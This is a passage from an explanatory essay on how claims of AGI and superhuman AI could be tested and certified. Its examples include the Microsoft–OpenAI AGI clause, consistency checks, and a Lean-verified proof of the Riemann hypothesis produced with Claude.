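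Aaronson answered that the simulated Einstein doesn't search blindly, because he has the real Einstein's talent for finding promising theories as well as the extra speed. This seems right, but Pinker's point about experiments still holds, so a thousand times more thinking need not produce a thousand times more science.

In Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker compares superintelligence to Superman's powers. He argues that anyone can define a being that flies, sees through walls and has enormous strength, and would recognise one on meeting it, but that no single thing called "superpower" produces all these abilities. Engineers who want flight or X-ray vision have to build each separately.

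This comparison concedes that people would recognise superintelligence if they saw it. If so, a claim that it exists has observable consequences and can be tested, and the remaining question is whether anybody can build it. Aaronson's best reply, on the bundling of abilities, is that general-purpose computers send messages, play music, keep accounts and simulate physics because all of these turned out to be computation, though a nineteenth-century sceptic could have called such a machine an absurd combination of unrelated wishes.

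Nobody knows whether intelligence will turn out the same way, but the evidence has changed since 2022. Pinker expected separate gadgets, but Astra is a single model that scores highly in research mathematics, operating a computer and learning unfamiliar games. He could answer that its makers had to train each skill deliberately, or that Astra still can't look after a baby. A model that became good at many useful things nobody had trained it to do would be stronger evidence against his theory.

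### A contract that depended on the word

For several years, a great deal of money depended on the definition of AGI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and another $10 billion in 2023, in return for rights to use its technology. OpenAI insisted on a clause that would end Microsoft's rights to later technology once OpenAI reached AGI. It regarded AGI as too important for a single company to own. The table is based on Huxiu's account of how the clause changed.

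| Version | What would end Microsoft's rights |
|---|---|
| Original clause | OpenAI's board declares that the company has reached AGI |
| 2023 | As an additional trigger, a system can generate profits of a certain size, reportedly around $100 billion |
| October 2025 | An independent panel of experts has to confirm any declaration of AGI |
| April 2026 | The licence ends in 2032 and the revenue share in 2030, whether or not anyone declares AGI |

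The original clause let OpenAI decide whether AGI had been reached. OpenAI would have had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft would have had a reason to dispute it. According to Huxiu, the contract never clearly defined AGI.

A profit figure is much easier to check, but profit depends on competition as well as ability. If five companies built AGI in the same year and undercut each other's prices, perhaps none of them would make $100 billion.

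The panel would have removed the conflict of interest but left the definition of AGI vague. Its members would have had to use their own definitions, and whoever chose the members could have strongly influenced the verdict. The dates that replaced the panel leave almost no room for dispute because they don't depend on progress in AI.

Huxiu declines to infer a motive from these changes, and companies can have many commercial reasons for rewriting a contract. Still, both sides had excellent lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, and they eventually stopped making the money depend on AGI. At the September briefing, a journalist asked Brockman whether he was formally announcing AGI. He replied that the term no longer affected the agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a spiritual concept, tied to the company's mission. Using the term would have had much greater consequences for him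 a year earlier.

Investors' expectations offer another test, one that doesn't require a definition of AGI. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that AGI should show up in real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. If investors expected AI to make the economy grow much faster, rates should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. He sees no sign of a rise on that scale, and cites a study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi that found long-term US government bond yields tended to fall around major model releases.

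This is a useful check on executives who predict 10% growth. But it measures what investors expect, so it is another form of opinion, although one that costs people money when they are wrong. The signal could also be hard to interpret. Halperin notes that fear of catastrophic risks from AI might drive investors from shares into government bonds, which would push yields down just when AI became most powerful.

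### What a certificate would need

Certifying AGI would have to begin with a written definition that specifies which abilities count, which people serve as the comparison, and how many failures the system may have. The parties should accept this definition before testing starts. They need to agree on what they will say if the system passes, but, like Marcus and Brundage, they don't need to agree that the definition captures the true meaning of AGI.

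The application should name one system, including its harness and tools, so that nobody can combine one model's proof with another's computer skills. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's sensible rule for harnesses. He would forbid any built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, and allow general settings available to every customer.

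Someone other than the developer should run the tests and keep the records. TNW reports that a *Fortune* journalist compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for Astra and found that five figures had changed. Astra's rate of made-up answers went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%, and the FrontierMath score of a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, fell from 87.8% to 78%. These may all have been honest corrections, but a certificate can't depend on numbers that one party can edit. The judges also shouldn't gain from the result. If nobody suitable is neutral, each side could appoint the same number of judges, and those judges could choose a chair.

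The procedure should also give critics a fair chance to find failures, perhaps by making Walsh's challenge part of the test. Critics would submit tasks, the organisers would check that most eight-year-olds can do them, and the system would attempt them all. The rules would need a limit on failures, because no amount of testing can show that the system never fails. If a system passes all of 300 tasks drawn at random from a large collection, its true failure rate on that collection could still be about 1%. (The chance of 300 successes in a row at that rate is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.) Tasks that critics pick for their difficulty are not a random sample, so the organisers should report those results separately.

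The right threshold also depends on what the certificate is for. A government that wants early warning of dangerous systems should set a low threshold, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed danger. A contract that strips a company of rights worth billions needs a much higher one, so the same system could reasonably pass the first test and fail the second.

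## How performance beyond the best human experts can be checked

Certifying superhuman AI seems to require judges to recognise work better than anything they could produce themselves, whereas certifying AGI only requires them to recognise work as good as a person's.

Suppose an examiner writes the answer key for a very hard test and gets 90% of it right. A machine that answers every question correctly will score 90%, because it will be marked wrong wherever the key is wrong. To score 100%, a machine would have to reproduce all the examiner's answers, including the mistakes. So once machines are better than the examiner, a higher score no longer means a better machine. Essays and business plans have no answer key, and the examiner may prefer whichever sounds more convincing. A universal scale such as Legg and Hutter's would need no examiner, but nobody can compute it.

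People can often judge things they can't do, but only to a limited extent. Most concertgoers can tell a professional pianist from a beginner, though few could rank two finalists in an international competition. To check performance beyond what examiners can judge, testers need methods that don't depend on an examiner's skill.

### Ways round the examiner

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Most people would take a long time to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 1,022,117, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 1,009 and 1,013 work. Testers can use this difference when the question defines exactly what counts as an answer and checking one takes less skill than finding it. Computer security often meets these conditions. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI run that found and validated nearly a thousand flaws in Linux that let users gain permissions they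 shouldn't have, and a tester can confirm such a flaw by trying the attack. But to show that an answer was beyond the best people, testers also need to know that the best people tried and failed.

Direct competition works where the rules pick the winner. In chess, a player with rating A who meets a player with rating B should on average score

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2. A program rated 400 points above the world champion should therefore score about 91%. A spectator who understands none of its moves can still see that it won, and programs too strong for any person can play each other. Most work has no such rules, though. If people vote on which of two legal briefs is better, the result depends on their skill again.

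Testers can also look for answers that can't all be right, as Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). If a model gives a 40% chance that somebody will break a sprint record by 2030 and a 30% chance that somebody will by 2035, a tester who knows nothing about athletics can tell that at least one figure is wrong. The method requires a rule that holds whatever the right answer is. Fluri and colleagues found contradictions even in a chess program far stronger than any person, so failing such a check doesn't show that a system is below human level. Passing isn't evidence enough that a system is above human level, because consistent answers can still be wrong.

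Finally, testers can wait for real-world results. They can find out whether a vaccine designed by a machine prevents a disease even if nobody understands how the machine did it. But a fair test needs a comparison group and enough cases to rule out luck. If 1,000 fund managers picked shares at random and each had an even chance of beating the market in any year, about one of them would beat it ten years in a row.

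### What Lean checked

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. The proof is the best example so far of an answer that is easier to check than to find. Bernhard Riemann posed the problem in 1859, so the human baseline is more than 150 years of failure by excellent mathematicians.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number (one with a real and an imaginary part) and returns another. Riemann proposed that wherever the function equals zero, the input is either a negative even integer or has a real part of exactly 1/2. These zeros determine how much the number of primes below a given value differs from the standard estimate. If the hypothesis is true, for example, the estimate for primes below a trillion, about 37.6 billion, is off by no more than about 1.1 million. Computers can count the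 primes below a trillion, but the hypothesis also limits the error for all larger numbers.

Alpöge worked on the proof with an internal version of Claude for about six weeks. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code, but no proof that a person could read. The code is in Lean, a proof assistant that mechanically checks each step of a formal proof. Mathematicians were using Lean before AI could produce such proofs. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) recounts that in 2021 the renowned mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean users to check a complicated new proof.

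A Lean file states a theorem and gives its proof. A small program called the kernel accepts each step only if it follows from Lean's axioms or from something already proved. Someone without a proof can write "sorry" in its place and carry on. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) notes that the Riemann hypothesis had a formal statement in Lean with "sorry" after it. Alpöge and Claude supplied the missing proof.

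The kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow, regardless of who wrote the proof or why. Anthropic had a strong reason to want good news, since it floated on the stock market that same week, and language models make many mistakes, but neither fact weakens the evidence.

The day after the announcement, the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library of formal mathematics, certified the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the groups checked an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Two of the programs they used have been formally proven unable to accept an incorrect proof.

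Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 files of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis and ran three checkers in addition to Lean's own kernel. One accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Sutherland also found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the hypothesis had not been added as an assumption. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

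Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. The kernel also follows fixed rules, whereas a language model works statistically. For both reasons, using one computer program to check another's work is less circular than it may sound. All the versions share Lean's axioms, and by Gödel's theorem nobody can prove those axioms consistent without assuming something more. But ordinary mathematics makes similar assumptions, so this is not a particular reason to doubt Alpöge's proof.

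### What people had to judge

A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that this statement correctly expresses the famous problem it is meant to represent. A small error in that statement can make the theorem worthless. For example, "every zero of the zeta function with a real part above 5 has a real part of 1/2" looks like part of the Riemann hypothesis, but it is trivially true because the function has no such zeros.

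Such a slip was unlikely here because Alpöge took the statement from Mathlib, Lean's main library, rather than writing it himself. The project that produced it, described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), also formally proved a classic theorem about primes, which would have been difficult with faulty definitions. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the Mathlib statement. Anyone still in doubt can read the statement and the definitions it depends on, which is far less work than reading 17 million lines.

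People also have to work out why the Riemann hypothesis is true, and some mathematicians think this is the part that matters. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, who said that the object of mathematics is the question "why?" and that the proof doesn't answer it. It also quotes Brian Conrad of Stanford, who called it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it. In The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, Eugenia Cheng compared the AI proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest in the name of mountaineering.

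These are reasonable complaints about how to do mathematics, but they don't count against the result as a test of ability. The proof still shows that AI can help reach results that the best people couldn't reach alone, even if nobody learned much mathematics from its first version.

It is harder to tell how much of the achievement belongs to Claude. The mathematician Steven Strogatz described Alpöge and Claude as a very skilled jockey on a very fast horse. Alpöge, an accomplished mathematician, chose the approach. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov relied on a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a series of mathematical transformations, and Claude then determined how many were needed.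 He credits Claude with the crucial steps, but warned that his own account of them, which he took from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

Strictly speaking, the proof shows what an expert can do with Claude. To learn what Claude can do alone, somebody would have to give it an open problem of similar difficulty with no expert to suggest an approach. One success also doesn't give a success rate, because outsiders don't know how many other famous problems people at Anthropic tried with the same model, or how many attempts failed.

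### From 17 million lines to six pages

Mathematicians have made the proof much shorter since November. The table draws on Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* and MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026).

| Version | Length |
|---|---|
| Alpöge and Claude's original Lean proof, 20 November | 17.4 million lines |
| More readable Lean version by Luke Sernau of Anthropic, colleagues and Claude | about 300,000 lines |
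| Their compact Lean version, 25 November | 76,000 lines |
| Exposition by the rh-lean-roadmap project | 1,687 pages |
| Exposition by Bartosz Naskręcki | 1,155 pages |
| Outline of the main argument by Michael Rubinstein | 15 steps |
| *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* by Olga Holtz of Berkeley, 2 December | 6 pages |

Alpöge had also mentioned a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages, which he called unreadable. He later apologised for a joke about the page count, so that figure may not be reliable. The compact version passed its own independent checks. AI did much of the work on the two long expositions, and as of early December no independent person had fully reviewed them. Root.cz reports minor complaints about terminology and technical details, but no documented error that would invalidate the proof.

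The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to pay the $1 million it offers for a solution. MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* calls the hypothesis solved but notes that the institute listed it as "active" on 23 November. The institute's rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years after that, and general acceptance by mathematicians, so Alpöge could not win before late 2028. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from before AI, so the delay doesn't suggest that he doubts the proof.

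Alpöge published his result formally, as Lean code, and the Czech mathematician Vítězslav Kala told ČT24 that experts could check it so quickly only for that reason. By contrast, experts are fairly sceptical of the entirely human proof that Alessandro Masullo announced on the same day, according to ČT24's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy od AI je správný, věří matematik řešení „svatého grálu*.

### Results that are harder to check

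On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate Lean proofs of a 1979 conjecture that two classes of algebraic problem, VP and VNP, are different. The conjecture is related to the P versus NP problem and concerns quantities such as the permanent of a grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the permanent is ad + bc, while the more familiar determinant is ad − bc. Mathematicians know fast ways to compute the determinant of a large grid, and the conjecture implies that there are none for the permanent.

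Lean accepted both proofs, but the evidence is weaker than for the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's paper, which Claude wrote, states that whether its formal statements match the usual mathematical claims "was judged only by AI readers", as VentureBeat reports. Suppose the formal definition of "fast" accidentally allowed only n² steps for a grid of size n, when the real conjecture allows any fixed power of n. The theorem would then be far weaker than the conjecture, but Lean would still accept it. AI readers might well catch this error, but if they resemble the model that made it, they might also misread the definition in the same way. A few human specialists could settle whether the statements match by reading the definitions. Proving in Lean that the two companies' statements are equivalent would also help, since separate teams are less likely to make the same mistake.

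Even when a formal statement is accurate, people still have to check whether it matches the claim in the headlines. The Yang–Mills problem, another of Clay's prize problems, asks for a mathematically rigorous version of a quantum theory and a proof that it has a mass gap. Mathematicians and physicists who examined OpenAI's Lean submission reported that it contains such a construction, but the mass gap remains open. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result shows that the equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official problem allows such a force, but whether the equations can break down without one is a separate question.

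Proof assistants are least useful for claims about nature. On 25 November, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, posted an 83-page paper he produced with GPT-6 Astra. Physicists have tried for decades to combine quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity, and the paper proposes a way to do so for empty space. A theory of empty space would leave out matter, so it would not be a theory of everything, although some news outlets asked in headlines whether Astra had found one.

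The paper claims to recover known results, including the standard formula for the entropy of a black hole. A theory of quantum gravity should do this, but rival theories also reproduce that formula, so it is only modest support. If somebody translated the paper into Lean, the software could check its derivations, but not whether its equations correctly describe the universe. To test that, physicists would need an observation for which this theory and its rivals predict different results, like Eddington's observation of the eclipse. Such observations are hard to make, because the effects of quantum gravity should become strong only at energies about 10¹⁵ times those of the largest particle accelerator. Physicists dispute the paper, and no test can yet show whether it is a superhuman achievement or a sophisticated mistake.

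### Superintelligence and driving

After the Riemann announcement, Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived and welcomed the world to the "Singularity". Shane Legg responded more cautiously that week, raising his probability of AGI by 2028. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", since there are still no "level-5" cars, which could drive themselves anywhere a person could. He pointed out that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while companies have billions of hours of training data, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

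NDTV (2026) quotes some of the replies he received. One person said that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training, which is a fair objection to the 20-hour figure. Another said that superhuman self-driving cars already carry paying passengers. Even if that is true, the software in those cars is not the Claude that worked on the Riemann hypothesis, and two systems that are superhuman in different fields don't amount to one general system.

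Mathematics also suits AI better than driving does, because a model can attempt a proof many times and needs to succeed only once. If a model finds a correct proof in one of every 1,000 attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one in 5,000 independent attempts, and Lean will reject the failures. A car can't retry a left turn on a real street and keep the best attempt, so it has to succeed on almost every trip, and one that crashed once in 1,000 trips would be far too dangerous to sell.

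AI can most easily produce superhuman results in the fields where people can most easily verify them, because the same checker can be used for both. People who judge AI by its verified achievements will therefore tend to overestimate what it can do in other fields. Claude is much less narrow than a chess program, and the Riemann proof is better evidence of general ability than Deep Blue's victory was. But Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, so people outside Anthropic couldn't test whether the same system was also superhuman at diagnosing patients or planning a factory.

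LeCun's examples count against Musk's claim if superintelligence means outperforming people at nearly everything. They don't prove that superintelligence is far off, and a definition limited to intellectual work might exclude driving.

### Competing with an organisation

Genewein and colleagues' definition of ASI is even harder to test, because at virtually all tasks the system has to beat tens of thousands of experts who have ten years and the technology of 2010.

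The Riemann proof was fast enough, since it took six weeks and an ASI would have perhaps a year. But mathematicians worked on the hypothesis mostly alone or in small groups, and nobody knows what 20,000 of them could have done together. The proof is also only one task. *Calabi-Yau at 50* describes a more direct comparison, though on a much smaller project. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard began formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean on a multi-year grant. In 2026 Claude finished the formalisation in eleven days. People had already found the proof in the 1990s, so this tested speed at a known task more than discovery.

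Nobody will pay tens of thousands of experts to spend ten years on a test. A cheaper option is to use problems that large organisations have already solved, such as how to build a particular aircraft, but a model may have been trained on the solutions. Testers could instead use problems that organisations are working on now, but those organisations use modern tools, increasingly including AI, rather than the technology of 2010.

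A more practical test would compare a system with teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 people on shorter projects to find how large a team must be to equal it. The result would be informative even if no system came close to ASI. Extrapolating from 1,000 people to tens of thousands would still require an assumption about how well very large groups coordinate, which probably differs between fields. For example, extra people help a lot in surveying a coastline but may not help at all in writing a novel.

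The projects would also need results that people could compare without being as capable as the system. Faster software or a cheaper battery would meet this requirement, but a better constitution or a wiser foreign policy might take decades to assess, and historians would still disagree. "Virtually all tasks" includes many whose results are this hard to assess. A tester could therefore refute a claim of ASI by finding enough tasks at which organisations still do better, but could confirm it only for tasks whose results somebody knows how to check.
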